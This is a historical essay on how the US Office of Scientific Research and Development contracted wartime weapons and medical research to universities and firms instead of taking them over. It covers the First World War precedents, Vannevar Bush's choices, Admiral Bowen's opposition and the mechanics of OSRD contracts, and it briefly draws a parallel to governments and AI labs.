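# Wartime contract research under the Office of Scientific Research and Development, and what it implies for AI labs

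## American weapons research before 1940

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) was the civilian agency that ran most American weapons research outside the armed services during the Second World War. President Franklin Roosevelt created it in June 1941 out of a smaller body, the National Defense Research Committee, which had begun work a year earlier. It closed in 1947. Its director, the engineer Vannevar Bush, contracted with universities and firms, which did the research under their own management, rather than taking over companies or building a chain of government laboratories. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, count more than 2,500 contracts and over $536 million of spending. The contracts covered microwave radar, the proximity fuze (a radio device that detonates a shell near its target) and the first stage of the atomic bomb project.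 Governments that want the help of AI labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable AI models, now face a similar choice between hiring the private researchers and taking control of the organizations that employ them.

### Ways for a state to obtain research

The simplest course for a state is to employ scientists itself. The US Navy did so at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, whose staff built the first practical radar equipment in the country, according to the laboratory's history, *Thomas Edison's Vision*. Under a research contract, the government pays an outside institution, which it neither owns nor runs, to investigate a stated problem and report. Shortly before the war, the Civil Aeronautics Authority, which regulated civil flying, obtained studies of pilot selection and training from twenty-five institutions through the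 National Academy of Sciences, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*. A government-owned, contractor-operated plant or laboratory is a mixed form, which the state pays for and owns but a firm or university runs. The government owned Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and the University of California managed it.

In a state takeover, the government acquires ownership or direct control of an existing private organization. A takeover that lasts only as long as an emergency is called requisition. President Woodrow Wilson, for example, took possession of the railroads in December 1917, and the government returned them in March 1920. A permanent takeover is called nationalization, as when Britain took its coal mines into public ownership in 1947. A university can decline a contract or bargain over its terms, but the owner of a requisitioned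 railroad can do little except argue about compensation.

Research can't be bought at a fixed price per unit, as an army buys boots, because nobody knows beforehand what an answer will cost or whether there is one. The usual solution is cost reimbursement, under which the government pays the contractor's actual expenses instead of a price set in advance. If a physics department spends $40,000 on salaries and vacuum tubes for the project, it receives $40,000. The department also uses heat, a library and the university's bookkeepers. These general expenses, which nobody can charge to a single project, are called overhead, or indirect costs, and the two sides have to agree on how much of them the government will pay.

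Research contracts also need a rule for who owns inventions and who may use them. Title is ownership of a patent, and a license is permission to use the invention without owning it. If a radio company keeps title to a new circuit and the government gets a royalty-free license, the company can charge its competitors for the circuit after the war, and the government can put it in its own ships for free.

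### What the First World War had tried

The United States had tried several of these forms in 1917 and 1918, mostly in a hurry. The first attempt began with a May 1915 interview in the *New York Times*, in which Thomas Edison said the government should maintain "a great research laboratory" for military invention. Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels responded by making Edison head of a Naval Consulting Board, to which eleven engineering societies sent two members each.

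Much of the board's work was reading suggestions from the public. Counts of these range from 11,000 to the U.S. Navy's figure of more than 110,000. The National Park Service's *Thomas Edison in World War I*, which uses the lowest count, reports that the board seriously considered 110 ideas and that the Navy put one into use, a forerunner of the flight simulator. The Navy accepted none of Edison's own wartime inventions, according to the Thomas A. Edison Papers. Congress provided $1.5 million for the laboratory in 1916, but Edison quarreled with the rest of the board over its location and purpose, and construction did not begin until 1920. It opened as the Naval Research Laboratory in July 1923, nearly five years after the armistice.

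Academic scientists worked through a different channel, the National Academy of Sciences, an honorary society that Congress had chartered in 1863 to advise the government on request. In April 1916 the astronomer George Ellery Hale persuaded the Academy to offer Wilson its services, and that summer it created the National Research Council to list the country's scientists and equipment, appoint committees on important problems, and bring universities, industry and government bureaus together. By February 1917 Hale was complaining that, with a couple of exceptions, the Council had only set up "a formidable group of committees."

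The National Research Council had very little money. The National Academies' *World War I and the Creation of the National Research Council* puts its total income through the war at $347,550. Foundations and private donors met the early expenses, and almost three quarters of the first $195,650 of government money went to offices that exchanged technical information with the Allies. The Council had to persuade others to pay for actual research. It called more than forty physicists to Washington to discuss how to detect submarines, and a group at the Navy's laboratories in New London, Connecticut, developed a variant of a French listening device that could locate a submarine one to ten miles away. The National Academies say the device proved its worth in the last months of the war, though only after convoys had begun to reduce shipping losses. *Research and Development*, a chapter of an official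 Navy history, judges that listening devices "did not prove highly successful" and adds that echo-sounding equipment replaced them in peacetime. Either way, the Council had found the right people quickly but lacked the means to employ them.

The armed services had those means and used them by giving scientists commissions. When the Army's Signal Corps wanted a research division in July 1917, it made the physicists Robert Millikan and Charles Mendenhall officers and had them organize it. More than twenty members of the Academy went into uniform within a year. Younger scientists were more likely to go to the front. The Academy asked the War Department to give graduate students in science the same privilege as medical students, who could enlist in the medical reserve. The head of the draft replied that the Army had an "urgent need for young and healthy men," and offered deferment only to scientists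 already working in essential industries.

Research on poison gas moved furthest from civilian control. Distillations' *Chemical Warfare* (2015) traces its start to the Bureau of Mines, a civilian agency that understood toxic gases because they killed miners. Within two months in 1917, the bureau had offers of help from 118 chemists at twenty-one universities, three companies and three government agencies. The chemists first worked at their own institutions, and Yale built a toxicology laboratory under the bleachers of its athletic field. The bureau found scattered projects hard to manage, so it gathered the work at American University in Washington, where the payroll passed 1,000 within a year. Military leaders then wanted to centralize the work further under their own command. The bureau's director, Van Manning, argued that civilian chemists worked best under civilian control. President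 Wilson sided with the Army and in June 1918 transferred 1,700 chemists to its new Chemical Warfare Service.

The war ended five months later, too soon for anyone to tell whether Army control had improved the research. But the episode showed that a civilian program had little protection once the Army wanted it. The chemists had volunteered to help from their own laboratories, and a single presidential order put them under military command.

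The government's two large takeovers during the First World War were in transport and communications, not research. By late 1917 the railroads could not move the freight the war required, even though the companies had tried to coordinate voluntarily. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated them, told Congress that voluntary efforts could never do enough. According to Financial History (2024), the commission proposed either suspending most antitrust law so that the companies could operate as one, or having the government take possession of the whole system. President Wilson took possession of the railroads on December 26.

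Shareholders kept ownership of the railroads, though popular accounts often call the takeover nationalization. Wilson's Treasury Secretary, William McAdoo, ran the lines through a new Railroad Administration. According to EBSCO's *The Railway Control Act*, it left experienced managers in place on most lines and routed cargo without regard to who owned the track. In March 1918 Congress passed a law on compensation and promised to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty. The railroad unions lobbied unsuccessfully to keep them under government control. Martorelli (2024) calls the 26-month experiment "reasonably successful" but controversial.

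McAdoo's railroad administration showed that a government could run an industry through that industry's own managers if it settled compensation and set a date for leaving. It is a weaker precedent for research, because its job was to schedule familiar equipment over existing track. A central office has an obvious advantage at that task, but not in choosing which experiment to try next.

Radio came closer than the railroads to permanent state ownership. On April 6, 1917, the day the United States entered the war, Wilson ordered the government to take over every private station that the Navy needed and allowed it to close the rest. The Office of the Historian's *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917) gives enforcement to the Secretary of the Navy. Naval leaders had lobbied for a government monopoly of radio transmitters before the war, as Wave Farm's *United States Early Radio History* (2007) notes.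 After the takeover, the Navy began buying stations, and the magazine *Radio Broadcast* records that the government purchased all the medium- and low-power coastal stations of the American Marconi Company and similar ones from the Federal Telegraph Company. Congress never granted the monopoly, and commercial operators came back after the war. Radio is probably a more useful warning than the railroads for anyone who designs a temporary takeover, because the department that controlled it wanted to keep it, while the railroads were run by an emergency administration with a deadline.

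Officials remembered these episodes. NBER's *The Economics of World War I* summarizes the work of the economist Hugh Rockoff, who concludes that the war's greatest effect on the United States was perhaps on ideas about the proper role of government in the economy. In a later essay for VoxEU, he points to New Deal agencies that copied wartime ones. Federal officials in 1940 were therefore used to the idea of emergency control over industry, but they had much less experience paying others to do research.

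### Laboratories and money in the 1930s

The Naval Research Laboratory started with two divisions, radio and sound, and an operating appropriation of $100,000 for fiscal year 1924. Its budget had not passed $1 million by 1939. The laboratory was meant to be independent of the Navy's technical bureaus, which designed and bought equipment, so that production problems would not take up its time. But the bureaus paid for the research they requested, and the Bureau of Engineering financed about 80 percent of the work. That bureau also gained control of the laboratory in 1931 and kept it until 1939. *Research and Development* estimates that the Navy as a whole spent about $8.9 million on research and development in fiscal year 1940, roughly 1 percent of its expenditure.

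The Army divided its research among its branches. The Signal Corps worked on radio and early radar at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey. The arsenals, government factories with their own designers, improved guns and ammunition. One of them, the Springfield Armory, produced the M1 rifle that the Army adopted in 1936. That year the General Staff cut its research allocations by half because it believed that its range of weapons was adequate and that the money would be better spent on repair, replacement and production.

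Sources disagree about who was to blame for such small sums. NIST's *World War II Research*, a history of the National Bureau of Standards, states that in the decade before the war Congress appropriated every dollar the military requested for research. On that account, the services were short of money because they asked for little. *Research and Development* concedes that line officers and senior civilians with little idea of what science could offer often had the last word on how much to request. It also describes how "high authority" ordered the Navy in November 1939 to spend some $5 million, left over from a fund for experimental small craft, on twenty-three copies of a boat it had already tested. But it insists that the public would never have tolerated wartime levels of research spending in peacetime. Both accounts can be right, because Congress never received a large request and so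 never had to refuse one.

Aviation research was better organized. In 1915 Congress set up the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal agency under civilian direction. Its twelve members served without pay. Seven came from the Army, the Navy and government scientific bodies, and the other five were experts in aeronautics and related fields. The committee had its own laboratory and wind tunnel at Langley Field, Virginia, and could also contract with universities and industry. No comparable body existed for guns, radio or explosives.

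The federal government funded little research outside its own laboratories before 1940. Gross and Sampat find that the only real exception was agriculture, where Congress had supported experiment stations at state agricultural colleges since 1887. The National Institute of Health, created in 1930, had a small budget and spent most of it in its own laboratories. Bush later estimated that universities and medical schools spent $31 million on research in 1940, nearly all of it from endowments, foundations and gifts. Scientists wanted autonomy, the government had to account for public money, and nobody had found terms that satisfied both. Neither the Roosevelt administration nor the Academy approved a 1933 proposal for federal support of scientific and engineering programs. *A Brief Analysis of University Research and Development Efforts* (Killian 1982) dates universities' entry into large-scale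 weapons research to 1940.

The National Research Council had survived from the First World War, and by the spring of 1940 its committees had more than 1,100 members. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Corps, later called the National Academy of Sciences and the Council "a tower of strength" and described how they sent his technical problems to scientists around the country. But Arnold had to bring them the problems, and the Academy's president compared it to "a doctor waiting for clients." The Academy could not offer unsolicited advice or demand information that a department chose to withhold. It also received no appropriations of its own, and a ruling of the Comptroller General required it to advance the working funds for any research it administered for federal agencies.

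### Bush, Conant, Compton and Jewett

That president was Frank B. Jewett, a physicist who also headed Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of AT&T. He had known Vannevar Bush since 1917, when both worked on submarine detection at New London. Bush then taught electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he built an early mechanical computer, helped found the company that became Raytheon, and rose to vice president. In January 1939 he moved to Washington to become president of the Carnegie Institution, a private foundation for scientific research, and that October he became chairman of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics.

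Karl T. Compton, a physicist, was president of MIT, and James B. Conant, a chemist who had worked on poison gas for the Army in 1918, was president of Harvard. The four men knew one another well and together led two of the country's strongest research universities, its largest industrial laboratory and its academy of science. They had been discussing for months how to mobilize scientists for a war they expected the United States to enter. Bush learned from inquiries in Washington that the military had little idea what science could provide and scientists did not know what the military needed.

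## Why Bush chose contracts, 1940 to 1941

By May 1940 Bush had turned these conversations into a draft bill. John Victory, the secretary of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, wrote it at his direction. It proposed a similar committee to "co-ordinate, supervise, and conduct" research on every kind of weapon except aircraft. OSRD's official historian, Baxter (1968), describes the bill's terms in *Scientists Against Time*. The President would appoint up to twelve unpaid members, including two each from the War Department, the Navy Department and the National Academy of Sciences. The committee could contract with universities, companies and individuals for studies and reports. The plan therefore already included the power to contract for research, as well as to conduct it directly, before Bush took it to Roosevelt.

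Germany invaded France on May 10, and within five weeks its troops were in Paris. Oscar Cox, a Treasury lawyer, found a way to set up the committee without waiting for Congress, according to David Allison's history of radar for the Naval Research Laboratory. In 1916 Congress had created a Council of National Defense, made up of cabinet secretaries, to coordinate industry. The Council had been inactive for years but still existed in law and could create a committee. Owens (1994), in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*, notes that using the Council gave the committee a quick legal basis for its contracts and easy access to the President's funds.

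Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, arranged for Bush to see the President on June 12. Bush brought four short paragraphs on one sheet of paper. He recalled thirty years later that he was out in less than ten minutes with "OK-FDR" on the page. He had written in the outline that the committee would "supplement, and not replace" the research of the armed services. Roosevelt signed the letters of appointment on June 15. The members were Bush, Compton, Conant, Jewett, the physicist Richard Tolman of the California Institute of Technology, the Commissioner of Patents, a general and an admiral. Before he agreed to serve, Conant asked only whether the committee was real and whether Bush would head it.

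The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) was created on June 27, when Roosevelt approved an order of the Council, according to the National Archives' *Records of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*. The order allowed NDRC to conduct research, to use government laboratories and transfer money to them, and to make contracts with outside institutions. It did not specify which of these the committee should prefer. Gross and Sampat write that the members decided to contract research out at their first regular meeting, on July 2. Baxter's account of the same meeting mentions only Tolman's election as vice-chairman and a request for help from the Academy and its Research Council. The committee had eight members and no laboratory, so they may have seen contracting as the obvious way to begin rather than as a decision.

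They expected to start small. At a breakfast in June, Bush suggested that the committee might spend $5 million in its first year, and some of those present thought that was very high. On July 8 he asked the Bureau of the Budget for $10 million and got $6.5 million.

### The alternatives in 1940

The services could have expanded their own laboratories, but General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, did not ask for this. He expected urgent procurement problems to swamp the Army's research establishments, and he offered to transfer projects and money to NDRC. On June 17 General Arnold took Bush to Wright Field, the Army's aviation research center in Ohio, to look for work that universities could take over. Baxter adds that government laboratories had trouble attracting outstanding scientists in peacetime because industry and universities offered better pay and more freedom.

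Germany came closest to relying on military and industrial laboratories alone. According to Baxter, it made little use of academic scientists for war research until 1942, and it drafted thousands of scientists, then released several thousand of them to laboratories in 1943. Baxter was writing the victors' official history, but the German official in charge of mobilizing researchers made the same complaint shortly before the surrender. Britain is harder for defenders of Bush's system to explain, because much of the money for its civilian war research came through military channels, yet Bush conceded in a 1968 foreword to Baxter's book that the British "made the system work." So leaving out academic scientists probably harmed Germany more than military funding did.

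A second possibility was to put scientists in uniform, as the Signal Corps had done in 1917. Conant expected this to happen again. In his 1970 memoir, which Allison quotes, he recalls being surprised to learn that researchers would stay in their own laboratories as employees of a contractor, "neither civil servants of the federal government nor soldiers."

The government could also have gathered scientists in a large new laboratory of its own. In *Science in the Defense Program*, a December 1941 speech to mechanical engineers, Jewett said that a movement in this direction had already begun when he and his colleagues were making their plans. He thought it would have left "a literal army of uprooted scientists" in Washington and other centers, waiting for equipment to arrive at hastily constructed buildings. NDRC nevertheless planned in October 1940 to put its largest project, the radar laboratory,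 at Bolling Field, an Army base in Washington next door to the Naval Research Laboratory. The committee chose MIT instead because of delays and doubts about how the Navy would react.

Finally, the National Academy of Sciences might have run the program. It had the prestige and the committees, but it demurred at the suggestion that it direct wartime research, according to the National Academies' *The Postwar Organization of Science*.

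### What the law could compel

The government did have some power to compel firms. When Bush met Roosevelt, the main statute was the National Defense Act of 1916. It let the President place compulsory orders with manufacturers and seize the plants of those that refused, but only in wartime or when war was imminent. Section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act, which became law on September 16, 1940, gave him a similar power without that condition. Acting through the War or Navy Department, he could order a firm to supply any product or material it usually made or was able to make. The order took precedence over the firm's other business. If the firm refused, the government could seize the plant immediately, and those responsible risked up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine. The government had to pay fair compensation whether the firm filled the order or had its plant seized.

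This power was poorly suited to research. It covered goods that a company already knew how to make, and the statute gave it to the President and the two service departments, not to NDRC. An officer who took possession of an industrial laboratory would have controlled the building and the instruments, but would still have needed the physicists to stay and think hard about his problem. The same act also created the peacetime draft, which was more of a threat to laboratories than a help because it could take their younger staff.

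Patent law allowed a different kind of compulsion. Under an act of 1910, which Congress strengthened in 1918, the government and its suppliers could use a patented invention, such as a circuit in the Navy's radios, without the owner's consent. The owner could only sue the United States for reasonable compensation. But the law gave the government no claim on a company's unpublished know-how or its engineers' time, which were what NDRC mostly wanted.

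Roosevelt seized plants repeatedly during the war, nearly always because of labor disputes. In June 1941 the Army took over a North American Aviation factory in California to end a strike. In December 1943 it took over the Baltimore works of Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm and a major OSRD contractor, to restore production after white employees struck over shared washrooms. The government does not seem to have seized any firm or university to get research out of it. It is harder to tell how often military suppliers used OSRD contractors' patents without permission, because they did not need permission and court records show only the cases in which a patent owner sued.

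When several companies refused to sign contracts because of the patent terms, NDRC negotiated new terms, which also suggests that compulsion was not a serious option. Senator Harley Kilgore later proposed much stronger powers over industrial research, but by then OSRD had been working through voluntary contracts for years.

### Reasons for the choice

Most explanations of why Bush chose contracts come from people who took part. Bush and Conant published their memoirs in 1970, and Baxter had OSRD's cooperation. Gross and Sampat repeat the historian Daniel Kevles's warning that participants had policy agendas when they wrote about the agency. In his 1968 foreword, for example, Bush called independence from military control the "essential element" of OSRD and complained that the United States, then fighting in Vietnam, had lost that relationship between civilians and officers. The documents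 from 1940 and 1941 support the practical reasons for contracting better than the ideological ones.

Bush promised from the start that NDRC would supplement the services' research. The promise appears in the outline he gave Roosevelt, and the order of June 27 told the committee to "aid and supplement" the services' work. After making it, he could hardly take over the Army's and Navy's laboratories, and large government laboratories under NDRC would have looked like replacements for them. Contracts let him add to the country's military research without touching what the services already had. He limited NDRC's role in other ways too. He kept it out of general research on steelmaking and synthetic rubber, and in July 1940 he supported a separate National Inventors' Council to sift suggestions from the public, a chore that had taken up much of the time of Edison's board.

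The dates support the claim that contracts were fast. On August 29, 1940, the committee approved contracts for chemical research with nineteen institutions. The institutions agreed to start before anyone had written up the contracts, and work was well under way when the September term began. By comparison, the Naval Research Laboratory had opened seven years after Congress first funded it.

There is also good evidence from 1940 that the committee wanted people and equipment already in universities. Jewett wrote to the heads of 725 colleges and universities to ask about their staff and facilities. Conant then wrote to fifty institutions with extensive facilities for advanced research, asking them to list only the fields in which they were "exceptionally qualified." By early August the staff had compiled the replies into a directory they called "the Bible." The committee decided to make lighter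 demands on industrial scientists at first, because it could see that companies were about to receive enormous weapons orders. University presidents liked the arrangement because it let them keep their staff together.

But this argument for leaving scientists where they were weakened quickly. In December 1941 Bush was still telling people that most scientists worked in their own laboratories, although the radar laboratory at MIT had been drawing physicists from other universities for a year. The chemists resisted central laboratories for many months, then built several because keeping scattered groups informed of one another's progress had become too difficult. The government kept using contracts because it could pay a university to host other institutions' scientists as easily as to employ the university's own.

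The example of the aeronautics committee explains NDRC's form better than its use of contracts. The committee's secretary wrote the first draft, and Jewett called the committee a "prototype" in his 1941 speech. Bush copied its unpaid members, its mixture of civilians and officers, and its budget separate from those of the Army and Navy. But the committee placed only a limited number of contracts. If Bush had copied it faithfully, he would have built a laboratory like the one at Langley Field.

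The evidence that scientists' dislike of military command shaped the plan comes mainly from memoirs. Bush wrote in 1970 that the program might have lost its independence if it had worked through established channels, and he cheerfully accepted the charge that NDRC was an "end run" by a small company of scientists and engineers. Conant's recollection of 1918 also supports this explanation. The closest evidence from the time is Jewett's remark in his speech that military men tended to hamper research projects by imposing the requirements of current practice on them. He was objecting to officers choosing the research, and the objection would apply equally if civilians did the research under those officers. The historian Andrew Jewett, in *Office of Scientific Research and Development*, argues that contracts eased scientists' fears that strict government control would come with public money.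 Contracts may well have had that effect, but this does not show that Bush chose them for that reason.

Bush's politics are the least well documented of these motives. Owens describes him as a believer in individualism and private enterprise, and quotes a letter in which he criticizes the New Deal's "urge for a great bureaucratic organization controlling everything in sight." Bush wrote the letter in 1947, after two years of arguing over how to organize postwar science. He very likely held similar views in 1940, and they would have made contracts attractive to him. But Hopkins and Cox, who got the plan approved, were New Dealers, and they evidently found nothing in it to object to.

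### Admiral Bowen's challenge

The strongest resistance came from Rear Admiral Harold Bowen, who represented the Navy on NDRC and directed the Naval Research Laboratory. He agreed with Bush that the country had neglected military research, but he wanted to build it up inside the Navy. Allison follows the dispute through Navy letters and hearings from 1940 and 1941, so this part of the story relies much less on memoirs.

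Bowen cooperated with NDRC at first. In September 1940, when the head of the Army's Signal Corps thought it undesirable for a visiting British mission to share technical secrets with NDRC, Bowen helped arrange the Navy's consent. By December he was worried, and he drafted a letter to Navy Secretary Frank Knox proposing that his laboratory become a "Navy Research Center" with authority over all naval research. NDRC expected to commit $6.5 million by the following July, and had allotted almost $1 million to radar work at MIT alone. Bowen put his own laboratory's expenditures for 1941 at $865,000, or $2.25 million including projects the Navy's bureaus had set up. He argued that with enough money his laboratory could have started all of NDRC's naval work earlier, and would have finished some of it. In the final version of the letter, dated January 29, 1941, he warned that NDRC would "eventually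 supplant instead of supplement" the services' research.

Bowen had a point about the money, but his plan alarmed the bureaus, which controlled most of the Navy's research funds. The director of fleet maintenance called it a case of the "tail wagging the dog." The director of fleet training thought that the Navy could get the help of such outstanding people only through NDRC, and that their prestige would bring in far more research money than the Navy could obtain. The General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised the Secretary, held a hearing on March 11 and rejected the plan eleven days later.

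Bowen had meanwhile damaged his own case in a quarrel about submarine detection. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had reported to him in January that the Navy's supersonic detection equipment often failed in poor water conditions, and that the Navy should investigate other methods, including audible sound. He held the report for more than six weeks, then forwarded it with a letter saying that the only apparent reason to accept the advice on audible sound was pressure from "certain well-known scientists." At the General Board's hearing on March 28, which Bush and Jewett attended and Bowen did not, one admiral said that no scientist could be as wrong as "a man who shuts his mind to investigation."

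In 1955 Bowen wrote to his old laboratory to ask whether anything had come of the idea. The head of its sound division replied that research since 1948 had obtained much longer ranges with lower frequencies, but that the prewar limits on the size and weight of equipment would have made lower frequencies futile. So Bowen may well have been right about the equipment of 1941, but he should not have treated the question as closed.

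Knox then turned to Jerome Hunsaker, an aeronautical engineer and Naval Academy graduate. *The Evolution of the Office of Naval Research*, an account by the Bird Dogs, reserve officers who served under Hunsaker, reports that Rear Admiral John Towers had suggested him. Hunsaker was hardly neutral, since he taught at MIT, was treasurer of the National Academy of Sciences and had succeeded Bush as chairman of the aeronautics committee. On June 27, 1941, he recommended appointing a coordinator of research in the Secretary's office to work with outside agencies, and transferring Bowen's laboratory to the Bureau of Ships. Knox ordered both on July 12 and made Hunsaker the first coordinator. In August another officer replaced Bowen on NDRC.

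Gross and Sampat credit Bush with winning this contest by lobbying other naval offices. But the letters in Allison's history suggest that he won in large part because the bureaus were defending their own budgets, which a civilian committee with its own money threatened less than an ambitious admiral did. Allison also doubts that even a much larger Naval Research Laboratory could have both met the fleet's urgent demands and done the microwave research that went to MIT. Robert Guthrie, one of the laboratory's radar engineers, agreed in a later interview. He thought that people who had worked there in the 1920s, when someone counted the pencils they took from the stockroom, could never have expanded on the scale that the newcomers did.

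### From NDRC to OSRD

NDRC's success in placing more than 200 contracts in its first year exposed the limits of its authority. The Library of Congress's guide to *The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) Collection* explains that NDRC could pay a university to show that a device worked, but had neither the authority nor the funds to develop and produce it. NDRC also had no formal way to coordinate its work with research by the services and the aeronautics committee, and its money came from the President's emergency funds. Bush wanted the power to build prototypes and a role in the military's planning of new weapons.

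NDRC's order also left out medicine. It covered only the "mechanisms and devices" of warfare, although disease had killed more American servicemen than battle wounds in nearly every earlier war. Several groups were competing to run wartime medical research, and Bush was reluctant to join them. He wrote in his memoir that medical men "tend to have more feuds than the rest of the population." According to Gross and Sampat, he agreed to take on medical research only after being assured that Roosevelt would back him in disputes with other agencies.

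Roosevelt dealt with most of these problems on June 28, 1941, when *Executive Order 8807* (Roosevelt, 1941) created the Office of Scientific Research and Development within the Executive Office of the President. The order tasked it with "creating, developing, and improving" weapons as well as studying them. NDRC became its weapons branch, with Conant as chairman, and a new Committee on Medical Research its medical branch. Both now recommended contracts to the director, who made the final decision. An advisory council included the heads of OSRD, its two branches and the aeronautics committee, along with representatives of the Army and Navy. Congress began to appropriate money for the agency directly.

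Bush became director, having "lobbied hard for the new setup," according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the atomic bomb. He now reported to the President and could use the prestige of the White House in dealing with other departments. The order authorized him to "enter into contracts and agreements" with individuals, universities, companies and other institutions, but it gave him no power to compel them to accept.

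It also did not give Bush a place in military planning. In May 1942 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, made him chairman of a committee on new weapons that included one general and one admiral. The committee met fifty-nine times before the war ended and sent the chiefs many studies, but Baxter reports that it never had contact with the officers who drew up the war plans.

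## How an OSRD contract worked

Bush decided which research the government would buy, though he had little influence on war plans. Irvin Stewart, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission, did much of the work of turning those decisions into contracts. He became NDRC's executive secretary in 1940 and later held the same post at OSRD. He had no good model to copy, and when he asked a Civil Service commissioner for advice, the commissioner sent him to Oscar Cox, the Treasury lawyer who had found a legal basis for NDRC. According to *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*, Cox's expertise was essential to the agency's success as a contractor.

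Stewart later wrote OSRD's administrative history, *Organizing Scientific Research for War* (1948). Historians still depend on it for procedural details, although he was describing a system he had largely built.

### From a military need to a contract

NDRC divided its work among sections, small groups of specialists that each covered one kind of problem, such as using microwaves to detect aircraft. Most projects began in the sections. Others came from Allied governments or from the Army and Navy. By the time the committee formally existed, both services had given Bush lists of research they wanted. Bush recalled in 1970 that most of the worthwhile programs started in the sections, where civilian specialists met officers "who knew the problem in the field."

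Baxter describes an early project that moved quickly. At a meeting of NDRC's chemists in Washington on October 3, 1940, Linus Pauling of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) learned that the Navy needed a portable instrument to measure the oxygen in aviators' breathing equipment. He thought for several days about which physical property most sharply distinguished oxygen from other common gases, decided that it was the gas's response to a magnet, and designed an instrument that used it. Caltech then developed the device under an NDRC contract.

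In that case the section already had a contractor when it received the idea. More often it had to look for one, and it started with "the Bible," NDRC's directory of university laboratories. Stewart's business office kept the directory up to date and, after Pearl Harbor, made a similar survey of industrial laboratories and plants. That survey was mainly for the late stages of development, when it helped if the firm that finished a device could also manufacture it.

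The sections were supposed to choose whoever could get outstanding results soonest, which usually meant the institution that needed the fewest new people, instruments and buildings. If a device might go into production, they tried to avoid districts where war factories had already used up the labor. They also tried to spread the work around. Cost mattered only when other things were equal. NDRC was criticized for concentrating contracts in a few places, as its leaders had expected.

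OSRD chose contractors for their ability, and sometimes picked people who were new to a subject. The University of Nebraska got a contract to prepare certain arsenic compounds because a member of its faculty had done the most important recent American work on them. But Conant and a colleague asked Werner Bachmann, a chemist at the University of Michigan, to study explosives even though he knew little about them. Bachmann said his heart sank when they asked. Within a year he had developed a manufacturing process that, by Baxter's account, saved the government more than $100 million.

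Once a section had a contractor in mind, it wrote a proposal with a plan of work, an expected cost and a duration. The committee voted on proposals at its weekly meeting. It wanted assurance that "the work would be well done," and accepted either a strong proposal or a strong reputation as evidence. After June 1941 the vote was only a recommendation to Bush, and in urgent cases a section could go straight to him and get an immediate answer.

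The procedure worked less smoothly when a project involved more than one division. Gross and Sampat describe how NDRC's radar and gunnery divisions fought over equipment that used radar to aim guns. The agency resolved at least one of these disputes by creating a joint venture between divisions, and Bush resolved another by decree.

OSRD's medical branch, the Committee on Medical Research (CMR), instead mostly waited for laboratories to propose research, though it approached investigators directly when nobody had offered to study a problem it cared about. Thirty-three National Research Council committees, with 221 medical researchers among them, reviewed the proposals and gave each a letter grade. CMR usually followed their advice, and Bush again made the final decision. Outside experts now routinely grade scientific proposals, but nobody had done this on such a scale in medical research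 before.

A project could get through review within a week. Drafting and signing the contract took longer, so OSRD sent the contractor a letter of intent to confirm that a contract was coming and that work could begin. Stewart wrote that contractors "almost invariably" started this way, weeks or months before anyone signed. Baxter credits Stewart with a system that kept ordinary contracts moving while difficult ones got special treatment. He adds that a small agency was bound to be quicker than a large one. Either Bush or Stewart could approve a contract immediately, whereas a big department might need two weeks to get the necessary agreements.

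The arrangement required a good deal of trust. In July 1941 Congress was late in passing the annual appropriations, leaving OSRD briefly unsure of its funding. MIT's trustees agreed to guarantee up to half a million dollars in salaries for key staff at its radar laboratory, and John D. Rockefeller Jr. personally agreed to guarantee another half million. Congress soon provided the funds, but a small college without wealthy friends would have found it much harder to keep a project going during the delay.

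Contracts were short, often six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work was going well. A section could therefore end a disappointing project by letting the contract run out. The contractor, which might have hired staff and released professors from teaching, had only that understanding to plan on.

Regular reports gave the sections a basis for deciding which contracts to renew. The American Institute of Physics catalog entry *Office of Scientific Research and Development, 1939-1950* lists bimonthly and final project reports among the agency's files, along with monthly reports of actions taken on contracts. The contractors' technical reports alone fill 487 rolls of microfilm. In medicine, the reviewing committees also followed the work and advised CMR which projects to push forward and which to drop.

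### What the government bought

The most important term of the contract was the performance clause, a short statement of what the contractor had to do. The contractor agreed to conduct "studies and experimental investigations" of a given problem and to submit a final report by a certain date. Stewart explained that OSRD stated the objective in general terms and did not try to dictate the method, so that the contractor would be free to decide the details.

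Under such a clause, a laboratory did not have to deliver a working device. If Pauling's magnetic method had failed, Caltech could have met its obligation by investigating the problem competently and reporting that the method did not work. Some projects did fail. Gross and Sampat (2021) note in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* that CMR supported a large effort to synthesize penicillin and worked with other agencies on a separate effort to produce more of it from mold. The chemists did not find a practical synthesis during the war, and the supply came from mold.

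Bush explained the reasoning in a letter to Senator Harley Kilgore in December 1945. Since neither side knows what the research will find, he wrote, a research contract cannot contain specifications or restrict the methods. The government cannot ask for competitive bids, because the bidders would have nothing definite to price. It also cannot demand a performance bond, a guarantee that pays the buyer if the contractor fails to deliver. The contractor "gives full performance merely by applying his skill and facilities" and reporting the results.

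This left the government with few legal remedies against a contractor that worked honestly and found nothing. It protected itself mainly by choosing good people at the start, watching the reports, and declining to renew contracts. The sections had to know their fields so well partly because inconclusive research can't be checked against a specification, as a truck can. Only another chemist could tell whether six months of inconclusive chemistry had been a good use of time.

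The historian Daniel Fox called OSRD contracts "part contract and part grant," and Bush liked to talk about "giving a man his head." But Baxter insists that scientists on these contracts "were hired to hit an assigned target." The government was not paying to advance pure science or to support universities. Researchers had a lot of freedom to choose their methods but much less to choose their subjects, except in medicine, where they proposed most of the projects themselves. Public Health Service officials, who fought Bush for control of medical research, preferred true grants, under which the investigator picks the problem and has no deadline for an answer. The National Institutes of Health largely went back to grants after the war.

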